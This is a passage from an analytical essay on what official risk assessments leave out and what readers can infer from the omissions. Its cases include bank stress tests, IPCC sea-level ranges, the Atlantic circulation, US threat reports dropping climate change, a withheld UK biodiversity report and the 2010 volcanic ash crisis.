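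Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the test easily. Its core capital, the cushion that absorbs losses first, was 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets in the adverse scenario, against a pass mark of 5%. Less than 12 weeks later it was close to collapse. It owned a large stock of government bonds and had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing that lenders would no longer renew. In October the Belgian state bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing. The test had measured whether Dexia had enough capital, but not whether it could keep borrowing.

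According to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011), the European Commission argued that Dexia's result did not reflect badly on the stress test, because the market for government debt had deteriorated since July. The market had deteriorated, but investors were worried about Greece well before the test. Andrea Enria, the EBA's chairman, conceded to a parliamentary committee that the test had failed to reassure markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures". Later that autumn the EBA told banks to build up more capital, including a buffer that reflected the market prices of their government bonds.

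Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever having taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. In 2018 Congress had raised the threshold for mandatory annual tests from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and the Fed then chose to test most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion every two years. Silicon Valley Bank grew past $100 billion in 2021. Because the rules gave newly eligible banks time to prepare, its first test would have been in 2024.

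The Fed's 2022 test would probably not have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's problem anyway. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise, because new ones pay more. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which short-term rates stayed near zero and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to about 0.75%, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The Fed published this scenario in February 2022, when American inflation was above 7%. It began raising rates the next month, and by February 2023 its main rate was above 4.5%. The bank then sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

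Supervisors have since widened the range of shocks. European supervisors assumed high inflation and higher interest rates in their 2023 test. In 2024 the Fed added an exploratory exercise in which large banks suddenly had to pay more to keep many of their deposits, though the results did not affect banks' capital requirements. In 2025 it proposed publishing its models and draft scenarios for comment, and in February 2026 it decided to leave the capital requirements based on its stress test unchanged until 2027. Publishing a scenario in advance lets outsiders point out a missing shock, but it also makes it easier for banks to arrange their holdings to do well on the included shocks.

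The Fed's stress tests still have important gaps. The Fed tested 31 banks in 2024 but only 22 in 2025, because many mid-sized banks were still on the two-year cycle. Its main scenario in 2025 was again a recession in which short-term rates fell almost to zero. The main test still measures capital, so it does not show whether a bank could survive a run like the one that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail.

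Supervisors can fairly reply that a stress test measures how banks would cope under stated assumptions and does not forecast what will happen. Nobody can test every shock, and putting all banks through the same one makes their results comparable. But if this defence is right, officials should not present a pass as general reassurance. Supervisors also tend to choose shocks they find plausible, so the assumptions that stop them noticing a danger can keep it out of the test as well.

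If a stress test leaves out a shock, outsiders can partly make up for the omission when supervisors publish what each bank owns. The 2011 European test disclosed banks' holdings of government debt, so a sceptical reader that July could have applied a 50% loss to Dexia's Greek bonds. The reader would still have had to guess when lenders would stop funding Dexia.

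## Standards of evidence: climate effects left without a number

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007) projected that the average sea level in the 2090s would be 18 to 59 cm higher than in 1980–1999. The table heading above these figures was "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The supervisors who ran Europe's 2011 bank test also left a risk out of their scenario, a government default, but readers had to study the method to find that out.

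The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land enters the ocean. Greenland and Antarctica can lose ice when the surface melts or when their glaciers slide into the sea faster. In 2007 scientists could model the melting reasonably well, but they had no models of some key processes that could make the ice slide much faster. The IPCC listed this among its main uncertainties.

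### What the 59 centimetres contained

Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation at the meeting that approved the summary, broke down the figure for RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. For the scenario with the highest emissions, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of water and 12 cm from mountain glaciers. Changes at the surface of the ice sheets reduced the total by 3 cm, because the models predicted more snow in Antarctica. The IPCC then added 3 cm for faster-flowing ice, assuming that the extra loss observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate throughout the century. The total is 40 cm, and 59 cm is the top of the uncertainty range.

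The models behind the sea level projections in the IPCC's 2007 Summary for Policymakers left out the full effects of changes in ice-sheet flow "because a basis in published ...". The Summary estimated that if ice loss from faster flow grew in step with global temperature, it would add 10 to 20 cm to the top of the projected range. It said that larger values "cannot be excluded", but that the process was too poorly understood to judge their likelihood or give an upper limit.

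This exclusion was deliberate, and the reason for it was published. Readers of the UK's register seldom learn when officials have left out a danger for lack of evidence, and the US intelligence agencies gave readers no such explanation when they dropped climate change from their annual threat report.

Many journalists missed the note anyway. The IPCC's 2001 report had given an upper limit of 88 cm, so some articles reported a cut to 59 cm and others a cut to 43 cm. But 18 cm of the older figure was an allowance for uncertainty about ice on land, part of which the 2007 report moved into the text. Without that allowance, the 2001 limit was 70 cm. Rahmstorf's adjustments for the earlier end date and the narrower probability range bring that down to about 62 cm, so the projection had hardly changed. Pravettoni (2010), in *Global sea-level rise*, still wrote that the rise "will vary from 18 cm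 to 59 cm by 2100", although the next sentence mentioned the missing ice.

Scientists had become less sure about the ice. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces the IPCC's wording from 1990. In the first three reports, authors left rapid ice loss out of their tables because they thought a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet this century was "unlikely", of "low" likelihood or "very unlikely". Then researchers observed glaciers speeding up in ways that the models had not predicted. The 2007 authors no longer felt able to say how likely rapid loss was, so they took the ice allowance out of the range, which helped to lower the headline figure.

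According to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, the IPCC authors could instead have used the existing ice models with warnings, shown several rough estimates side by side, or called their range a probable lower bound. Several of them said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information available. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attributed the decision partly to the new science and partly to how the IPCC chose its writing groups and how their members worked together.

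Besides rapid ice flow, the sea-level range left out the extra warming that occurs when a hotter planet absorbs less carbon dioxide. Rahmstorf thought including it might add roughly 15 cm to the upper limit. Adding 20 cm for ice flow as well would have brought that limit to about 94 cm, and he concluded that a rise of more than a metre was possible.

### Likelihood, confidence and approval

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Authors might have high confidence that an event is improbable, or too little evidence to give a probability.

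The IPCC's guidance tells authors to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and to explain why they are presenting them, according to *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025). *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements as a dataset, notes that authors largely leave "very low confidence" statements out of the final reports. If a report doesn't mention an effect, its authors may have thought the effect improbable, or they may have had almost no evidence about it.

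If the likely range of sea level rise covers the middle two-thirds of the possibilities, there is about a one in six chance that the sea will rise above the top of that range. That risk may be acceptable for a car park that a city can move, but not for a nuclear power station.

Government approval can also affect what readers see. In 2007 the German delegation proposed taking the 3 cm for ice flow out of the table, so that the range would exclude changes in ice flow instead of including a guess at them. No one supported the proposal, and the authors said they opposed it partly because they could not recalculate the totals quickly. The delegation also wanted the summary to mention that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 against an observed 1.8 mm, but that comparison appeared only in the full report.

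Scientists, not governments, were responsible for the main omission. They had already left the extra ice flow, up to 17 cm, out of their totals in the underlying chapter. The chapter's table listed it separately, but in the summary's table only the heading hinted at it. Government approval may matter more for policy questions. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report. Their test case is the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions.

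### The number after 2007

Later IPCC assessments gave higher ranges and included more discussion of what those ranges left out. The figures below are for the highest-emissions scenario, except the 2001 limit, which covers all scenarios. The periods differ slightly.

| Report | Headline figure | What the authors wrote about rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Up to 88 cm by 2100 | Major loss from West Antarctica "very unlikely" this century |
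| 2007 | 26–59 cm by the 2090s | Could add 10–20 cm or more; likelihood unknown |
| 2013 | 52–98 cm by 2100 | Antarctic collapse could add up to several tenths of a metre (medium confidence) |
| 2021 | 63–101 cm by 2100 | Could add more than a metre in a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" |

The bottom of the 2021 range is above the top of the 2007 range. A planner who treated 59 cm as the worst case would have found 14 years later that scientists expected more than that under very high emissions, even without counting the most uncertain ice processes.

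The IPCC's 2013 report repeated its warning about Antarctica in the chapter text, the chapter table and the summary table. Kopp and colleagues checked whether the warning had worked by looking at five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 figures without an IPCC author to help interpret them. Four made some attempt to consider extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as the reason. The IPCC intended its likely range to have a probability of about two-thirds, but none of the five interpreted it that way. Four took the probability to be 90%, and would have thought a sea-level rise above the range much less probable than the IPCC did.

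The IPCC's 2021 report included the uncertain processes in its main tables and figures, in a separate low-confidence category. The sea-level graph in its summary shows the high-end storyline, a description of how events could unfold, as a dashed line. In this storyline, floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up early, the ice behind them retreats quickly, and Greenland also loses ice faster than projected. Sea level would rise about 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150, according to the ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*.

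The IPCC uses the label "low-likelihood" for outcomes whose probability is low or not well known, and Kopp and colleagues say that the second meaning is the important one here. The authors could not say how probable the storyline was, so the label could mislead readers into thinking they had found it improbable.

The sea level rise observed so far does not show how much the missing ice matters. Satellites measured 3.2 mm a year for 1993–2011, which a paper quoted by Skeptical Science found to be 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0 mm. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a rate of about 3.7 mm, and NASA scientists put it at about 4.5 mm in 2023, roughly double the 1993 rate. The 2007 report's projected rise of 18 to 59 cm from 1990 to 2095 averages 1.7 to 5.6 mm a year, so the current rate is still within its range. The excluded ice loss was mostly a concern for later in the century.

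### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues thought the 2007 projection was part of a pattern. They argued that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations, which found that sea level had risen faster than projected and Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk faster than the models simulated. IPCC projections had also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

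Their explanation starts with how scientists see themselves. Scientists value restraint, and a dramatic claim can look like a loss of objectivity. They also know that colleagues and critics punish false alarms more than failures to warn. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

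Political pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational, and no industry or party had a stake in that debate. Brysse and colleagues suspected that the tendency was stronger in groups that have to reach a consensus, as IPCC authors do.

If they are right, a general record of thoroughness overstates how well assessors cover dramatic dangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that scientists publish an estimate for 80% of ordinary serious effects, 40% of dramatic serious effects, and 10% of effects of either kind that are not serious. If an effect initially seemed to have a 10% chance of being serious, the lack of an estimate would lower that chance to about 2.4% for an ordinary effect but only to about 6.9% for a dramatic one.

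The evidence for the thesis is mixed, as Brysse and colleagues partly acknowledged. The cases they reviewed are a small share of all climate projections. Scientists had overestimated warming and sea-level rise in the IPCC's 1990 report, and temperatures had since been broadly in line with projections. The IPCC had also been slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a later expert review. Rahmstorf, too, had acknowledged that the gap between modelled and observed sea level might fall within the margin of error. When a newspaper essay claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, the climate researcher Alexis Berg replied on Science Feedback that scientists had been making broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

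*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) found a bias in the other direction. It used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from six rounds of IPCC reports and ten British and American news outlets. The summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the technical summaries, and the news outlets leaned further. Both stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges and conveyed greater severity mostly by emphasising the larger numbers. Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the IPCC whose 2008 comparison Brysse and colleagues had used, pointed out in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that three language models gave the same result.

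Both findings could be true. Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with the technical text, while Brysse and colleagues mainly compared projections with reality. In 2007 a journalist could stress 59 cm, the highest sea-level figure in the table, and still lead readers to underestimate how far the sea might rise.

### Ice cliffs and the cost of acting early

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a study in *Nature* in which Antarctica alone added more than a metre to sea level by 2100. They wanted to explain why the sea had stood 5 to 20 m higher about three million years ago, when the world was up to 3 °C warmer than today. In their model, warm air melts the surface of the floating ice shelves and the meltwater splits them apart. This exposes tall cliffs of ice, which collapse under their own weight, and each collapse exposes another cliff. Without this mechanism, the model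 did not produce large and rapid ice loss.

Lipscomb and colleagues explain that later work weakened the case. Nobody has observed such a chain of collapses at a present-day Antarctic ice shelf. In 2019 other researchers showed that processes besides cliff collapse could explain an ancient sea-level rise of up to 15 m. In 2021 DeConto, Pollard and others revised their assumptions about air temperature, and their estimate of Antarctica's contribution by 2100 fell to half a metre or less. In 2024 another team added cliff collapse to three ice-sheet models and found that the ice thinned and sped up in ways that tended to stabilise the cliffs. Lipscomb and colleagues see an emerging consensus that the sea will not rise by more than about 1.5 m by 2100, though West Antarctica could still retreat by other means in the longer term.

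Some planners had acted before this scrutiny. California's high-end projection of sea-level rise by 2100 went from 1.4 m in 2013 to 3.1 m in 2018, then down to 2.0 m in 2024. A city that had bought land to prepare for a 3 m rise could not easily get its money back. Lipscomb and colleagues therefore recommend that planners base spending only on projections with at least medium confidence, and use more speculative ones to test whether their plans could be adapted.

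The 2013 estimate of several tenths of a metre looks sensible in hindsight, since it is close to what DeConto and Pollard's team found eight years later. But that doesn't make 59 cm a worst case, because even the lower ceiling is more than twice as high. British scientists had handled the 2007 gap better than most. In 2009 they drew up a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning and monitoring, and compared it with the IPCC's range plus its estimate for faster ice flow.

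### How much research high warming gets

A danger may also go without a number because few people have studied it. In 2021 Florian Jehn and colleagues compared how often IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming with how probable that level was, and found that warming of 3 °C or more got less attention than its probability warranted. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues cited this work when they argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including societal collapse and human extinction.

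A common response is that researchers rightly concentrate on more probable outcomes, and that governments wanted to know about 1.5 °C and 2 °C because these are the Paris Agreement targets. Jehn and colleagues had already allowed for probability, so this response works only if they overestimated the chance of high warming. Critics argued that they had, because they used an older estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide when a 2020 estimate that the IPCC accepts was available.

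Emissions have also become less likely to follow the worst path. Kopp and colleagues noted in 2023 that current policies lead to emissions well below the highest scenario. When a 2026 update treated the highest scenarios as less plausible, conservative outlets presented it as proof that scientists had exaggerated, according to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* by the American advocacy group Media Matters.

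Lower emissions make high warming less likely but do not rule it out, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. If 4 °C of warming had a 5% chance and would do 20 times as much damage as 2 °C, its expected damage would equal that of 2 °C of warming that was certain to happen. Nobody can say whether 20 is the right multiple without studying 4 °C, and if few studies exist, the IPCC has little to assess.

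### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. This helps keep north-western Europe mild. Rain and meltwater make the surface water less salty and so less likely to sink, which could weaken the circulation or, past some threshold, shut it down.

In 2007 the IPCC judged that the Atlantic overturning circulation would very likely slow this century. The models' average was a 25% reduction by 2100 in a middling emissions scenario, with a range from zero to about 50%. The IPCC considered a large abrupt change this century "very unlikely" and said it could not assess longer-term changes with confidence. In 2013 it again used "very unlikely" for a collapse this century. In 2021, in its latest assessment of the physical science, it instead had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would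 happen before 2100.

The 2021 sentence replaces the 2013 probability with a rating of the evidence, although the two verdicts sound the same. The 2013 report put the chance of a collapse below 10%. Readers of the 2021 sentence learn that a collapse was not expected and that the evidence was moderately good, but they can't turn this into a percentage.

Scientists outside the IPCC disagree about the risk that the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures to estimate that a collapse could come around the middle of the century. Other researchers doubt that these temperatures are a reliable record of the circulation's strength, and a 2025 study of 34 climate models found that the circulation weakened but did not collapse, even under extreme warming.

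A "very unlikely" event can still be a serious risk. A 5% chance spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100 is about 1 in 1,500 a year, far above the 1 in 100,000 that UK officials generally require for the NSRA. In November 2025 Iceland's government declared a possible collapse a national security concern, so that ministries could plan for the worst case. That decision is compatible with the IPCC's judgement, because even a chance of a few per cent would justify it for a country that depends on the surrounding ocean for its climate and its fish.

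## Publication: risks assessed but kept out of the public version

Iceland's government announced its worry about the Atlantic circulation, but other governments have studied a danger, judged it serious and told the public little or nothing. The third step of the argument from silence fails in those cases because it assumes that assessors publish what they detect. In the formula, r is the chance that they do.

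The UK figures allow a crude estimate of r. The 2020 public register listed fewer than a third as many risks as the 2019 classified assessment. Officials may have merged some entries and left out mainly the lesser ones, so r was probably higher for a serious risk. If r was as low as 0.3, an omission should have lowered a reader's belief only slightly.

### Secrecy for ordinary reasons

In the foreword to the 2023 register, Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that officials had left information out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Readers could not tell from this whether officials had cut a figure, a paragraph or a whole risk.

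In the 2026 guide, the UK government describes its approach as "transparent by default" but acknowledges that "some highly sensitive areas are not published or individually listed". This appears in a passage about conflict and global instability, so readers at least know roughly where to expect gaps. The guide's examples of conflict risks include a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, but not one that does. That omission is not evidence that British officials consider a nuclear exchange involving Britain a minor risk.

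Officials can also hide a sensitive scenario inside a broader entry. The 2026 register has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but an entry that explained the easiest way to poison a reservoir would help attackers. A reader who finds no mention of a particular method therefore learns almost nothing about how much it worries officials.

Commercial confidentiality usually hides less. Suppose a company tells a department that one ageing factory makes most of the country's supply of a vital chemical. Officials could keep the company's name out of the register and still list a shortage of the chemical as a risk.

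Market sensitivity is more of a problem, because a public warning can cause the harm it describes. If a supervisor announced that a particular bank might fail, depositors would rush to withdraw their money, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did after it sold bonds at a loss. The worse the bank's condition, the stronger the case for saying nothing. Officials also have the most reason to keep quiet about the most dangerous attack methods. In both cases r is lower for grave dangers than for moderate ones.

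### Climate change in the American threat assessment

Each year the US director of national intelligence gives Congress an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment. In *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*, Erin Sikorsky (2025), a former intelligence officer who directs the Center for Climate and Security, traced its warnings about climate change back to 2009 and noted that they continued through Donald Trump's first term. In 2018 US intelligence agencies thought that warming, pollution, biodiversity loss and water scarcity might contribute to upheaval within the year. The 2025 assessment, published early in Trump's second term, omitted climate change.

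| Edition | Stated focus | Arrangement | What it contains on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Direct, serious threats, mainly in the next year | States, transnational issues, non-state groups | A section on environmental change and extreme weather |
| 2025 | The same | By actor, from drug cartels to North Korea | Melting Arctic ice as an opportunity for shipping and energy |
| 2026 | The same | The US homeland, then types of threat and regions | One sentence on extreme weather and migration |

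The stated focus was the same in all three years, so it can't explain the change. Under that focus, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) warned that climate disasters in poor countries would raise the risk of conflict over scarce resources, and that competition in a melting Arctic could lead to miscalculation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) still mentioned the melting ice, but as something that China hoped to exploit.

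When Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the 2025 report, Senator Angus King said that all 11 earlier reports he had seen on the committee had included climate change, and asked who had decided to leave it out, according to CNN's transcript, *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Hearing To Examine Worldwide Threats* (2025). Gabbard replied that the agencies had focused on the most extreme and direct threats, and that awareness of the environment they worked in was "a given". Asked whether the agencies had been told to say nothing about climate change, she answered, "I don't recall giving that instruction." Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) reported this as a denial, which is stronger than what Gabbard said.

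Gabbard's argument was partly justified. In 2009 the agencies themselves judged that climate change would affect the United States mostly indirectly, by harming other countries. A report organized by actor also has no obvious place for a danger that no particular actor poses.

But the next edition was no longer arranged by actor, and climate change did not return. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) predicted that extreme weather would continue to drive migration by making poor countries poorer and hungrier. It also described growing interest in Arctic shipping lanes as they became more accessible, without explaining why access was improving. The foreword cautions readers against assuming that every problem in the world is a direct threat to the United States, which might explain the omission. But the agencies did not apply that test strictly, since the same edition discusses the cost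 of European pensions and the threat from a code-breaking quantum computer that nobody has built.

The 2026 omission may have a different cause from the 2025 one. *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2026) reports that during 2025 Gabbard gutted the climate and environment office of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the report. Gabbard accused the office of pursuing a "political agenda" at odds with the president's priorities. The agencies had recent analysis of climate risks to leave out in 2025, but may have had much less by 2026. A year earlier, Sikorsky had told Axios that intelligence officers would learn that such warnings were unwelcome and would miss things as a result. If so, a fall in r one year lowers d, the chance of detection, in later years.

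### The British assessment of ecosystem collapse

The UK government published a report on nature and security after first holding it back. According to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*, officials had planned to release it in October 2025, before the COP30 climate conference in Brazil. It came out on 20 January 2026, after Ruth Chambers of the environmental group Green Alliance made a freedom of information request. Unnamed insiders told The Times that the report was delayed because it was "too negative", according to reddmonitor's *How the UK government suppressed, then ignored, its own report*.

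The published text of the UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) contains serious warnings. Officials judged with high confidence that every critical ecosystem was on a pathway to collapse. They saw a "realistic possibility", which British analysts define as roughly 40–50%, that coral reefs in South East Asia and northern forests would start to collapse from 2030, though they had low confidence in the timing. They also thought Britain, which imports 40% of its food, would be unlikely to maintain its food security if ecosystem collapse made countries compete for supplies. These judgements describe a reasonable worst case, as the entries in the NSRA do.

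Journalists and MPs soon learned that a longer version existed. The chair of Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee described the published document as "effectively the highlights" of an internal assessment that the government had never meant to publish. The committee had asked for the full version.

The public has to rely on leaks to know what the longer version contains. ITV News' *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash* reported that where the published text mentions water shortages in the Himalayas, the longer one warns of rising tension between China, India and Pakistan and a greater threat of nuclear exchanges. According to ITV, the longer version also names anthrax as a disease that could emerge from thawing ground, and predicts more polarised and populist politics in Britain as migration increases. Dyke's *No war on a dead planet* summarises a Times report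 that found much the same, along with warnings about eco-terrorism and about NATO being drawn into conflicts over farmland in Russia and Ukraine. The two accounts agree, but they may come from the same leak, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one.

Leaks are selective too, and journalists tend to choose the most frightening lines. "Almost certainly", which means a probability of at least 95% on the scale British analysts use, described the rise in tension between the three countries. Nuclear war was only a possible consequence. Murray's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* relayed a claim from The Times that officials had removed the prospect of food system collapse, but the published version still warns of "the collapse of major food sources" and predicts the displacement of millions of people and a greater likelihood of war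 between states.

Officials seem to have published the general warning and withheld the named countries, the nuclear scenario and the effects on British politics. Someone who read only the published version would have understood how serious ecosystem collapse is, but would have been wrong to conclude that officials saw no risk that it could lead to nuclear war. Nobody has published the reasons for the cuts. Officials could have been protecting relations with three nuclear powers, sparing ministers embarrassment, or both.

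### Withheld or never examined

When a public risk assessment leaves out a danger, readers may be unable to tell whether officials studied it and withheld their findings or never considered it. Neither kind of omission is much evidence about the danger, but they call for different responses. If an assessment exists, readers can press for its release. Otherwise, someone has to do the research.

Earlier editions are the easiest place to find evidence that a government has assessed a risk it now omits. The climate section in the 2024 threat assessment shows that the American agencies had examined the subject a year before they dropped it. Staff and budgets are also evidence, because a government rarely pays for a team, a stockpile or a research programme to address a danger it has never considered. When the spending stops, later omissions are more likely to mean that nobody is assessing the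 risk.

Officials sometimes reveal that an assessment exists without publishing it. Australia has assessed the security risks of climate change but kept the results private, according to Sikorsky, and the UK government has an AI risk register that it has not published. In such cases, readers cannot infer what the assessors concluded from the lack of a public warning.

Withholding a risk assessment may itself be a reason for concern. Suppose, for illustration, that a government withholds 40% of the assessments that find a serious danger and 10% of those that do not. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of serious danger would raise that estimate to about 31% on learning that the government had withheld an assessment. Failing to find an assessment would not have this effect, since there might be none. The inference also depends on the government's motives, because ministers may withhold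 a reassuring assessment that undermines their policy.

Questions in a legislature can help even when the answer is evasive. Gabbard did not tell King who had made the decision, but her reply that environmental awareness was "a given" made it hard to argue that the agencies had overlooked climate change. Public inquiries can reveal more because they can obtain classified papers. The entries released by the Covid-19 Inquiry showed that the classified estimate of deaths from an emerging disease had been higher than the public one. But inquiries usually follow disasters, so they come too late for a reader who wants to know whether to worry now.

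Some withheld assessments leave none of these traces. A reader who has looked for them and found none should still lean towards thinking that nobody examined the danger, except where officials would have had strong reasons for secrecy, as with weapons and attack methods.

### When a risk disappears between editions

When a risk disappears from official assessments after a change of government, the omission is mostly evidence about the government. Suppose a reader in early 2025 was 80% sure that climate change was a serious threat to American security, and thought that an administration hostile to the subject would omit it 95% of the time if it was serious and 99% of the time if it was not. The omission should lower the reader's belief only to about 79%. Suppose the reader also gave a 50% chance that political leaders were steering the report away from climate change, and only an 8% chance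 that the report would omit it without such steering, because earlier reports had covered it so consistently. The omission should then raise the reader's estimate of the chance of steering from 50% to about 92%. These figures are illustrative, and they depend on how the reader judges the administration.

A new president alone doesn't justify that suspicion, since the agencies kept warning about climate change throughout Trump's first term, which began in 2017. The suspicion had more support in 2025, when federal agencies were removing climate data from their websites, as Axios reported.

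When agencies have published their reasoning about a risk, readers can learn something about the risk itself from its later omission. In 2024 the American agencies discussed the "anomalous health incidents", unexplained symptoms that US personnel had first reported in Cuba in 2016 and that some people blamed on a foreign weapon. Most of the agencies had concluded that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. They explained that later medical and technical analysis had not supported critical assumptions behind the first cases, and admitted that gaps remained in their evidence. The 2026 edition does not mention the incidents. Readers can look up the 2024 reasoning and judge whether it justifies dropping the subject, though newer evidence may have overtaken it.

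An omission is evidence about a danger only if the reason for it concerns that danger. British officials took chronic risks off the register for a methodological reason, so the removal was not evidence of whether antimicrobial resistance had become less deadly.

It also matters whether an omission suits the people in power. At the same 2025 hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich asked why the report did not mention Canada as a source of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, when Trump had called the flow from Canada massive and used it to justify tariffs. Gabbard answered, much as she had on climate change, that the report focused on the most extreme threats, and said the main source of fentanyl was Mexico. This answer was more convincing than the one on climate change because the agencies had left out something the president wanted people to believe. Figures in the 2026 edition also support it. Seizures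 at the Canadian border had risen from 2 pounds to 77 pounds in three years, while officers had seized more than 11,000 pounds at the Mexican border in 2025 alone.

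## Hindsight: why regretted omissions are a biased sample

Britain's pandemic planning and the IMF's lack of alarm before the 2008 financial crisis are unusually well documented, because disasters followed and investigators obtained the internal papers. Nobody holds an inquiry into a danger that officials left out if it never happened. Anyone who judges official risk assessments by their famous failures is therefore using a biased sample.

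A fair judgement needs the number of dangers in each of four boxes. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period the numbers are these.

| | Happened | Did not happen | Total | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Omitted | 5 | 995 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

A listed danger was 40 times as likely to happen as an omitted one, so an omission was informative. A reader who had not seen the list would have given any one of the 1,100 dangers a 2.3% chance of happening, and learning that officials had omitted it should have lowered that to 0.5%. But five omitted dangers did happen, and an investigator who studied only the 25 dangers that happened would find that officials had missed one in five.

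The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, and nobody keeps a list of omitted dangers. Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, said in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011) that people wrote to him about dangers that did not quite fit the laws of physics. If most of the 1,000 are like that, leaving them out took no skill. Suppose that specialists would have taken only 50 of them seriously, and that all five disasters came from those 50. Then 10% of the plausible omitted dangers happened, compared with 20% of the listed ones, so omitting a plausible danger would be only slightly reassuring.

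Officials were not necessarily right to omit the other 45, either. A danger with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen, so the box for omitted dangers that never happened contains some serious ones. Famous failures make omissions look worse than they are, even though some mistakes go unnoticed because the danger never happened.

### Volcanic ash and solar storms

At the start of 2010, the British government's classified risk assessment included neither volcanic ash nor severe space weather, the solar storms that can disrupt satellites, aircraft and power grids. In April the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted. Authorities closed the airspace over Britain and much of Europe for a week while engineers worked out how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through.

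Volcanologists already knew about the danger. In 1982 a British Airways flight narrowly escaped disaster after an eruption in Indonesia, according to the Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010). The society reported that some earth scientists had been warning the government about Icelandic eruptions for years and felt that it had taken little notice. But the society wrote this five months after the 2010 Icelandic eruption, when scientists who had warned about something else had no reason to come forward. The British Geophysical Association (2010) reported that the ash was unusually fine by modern standards, so even people who expected an ash cloud might not have expected this one.

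Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the BBC that volcanic events should have been "on the risk register" (*We failed to predict that it was a likely event*, 2011). In the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), he called the omission "a very large error", because a volcano erupts in Iceland about every four years. Most of these eruptions do not ground British aircraft, but if one in ten did, the chance of such a grounding within five years would be about 12%, which would score 4 out of 5 on today's likelihood scale.

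Beddington also said that nobody had thought about Icelandic volcanoes. But according to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), the Commons committee found that in 2009 officials had dropped the risk of natural disasters disrupting aviation, despite warnings from earth scientists. Both accounts could be true if the people who dropped the entry had other hazards in mind. The omission therefore seems to have followed a decision, but the committee received no explanation for it and suspected a breakdown in communication between earth scientists and government, as Smulian (2011) reported in *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*. Miller could not find anyone who admitted responsibility.

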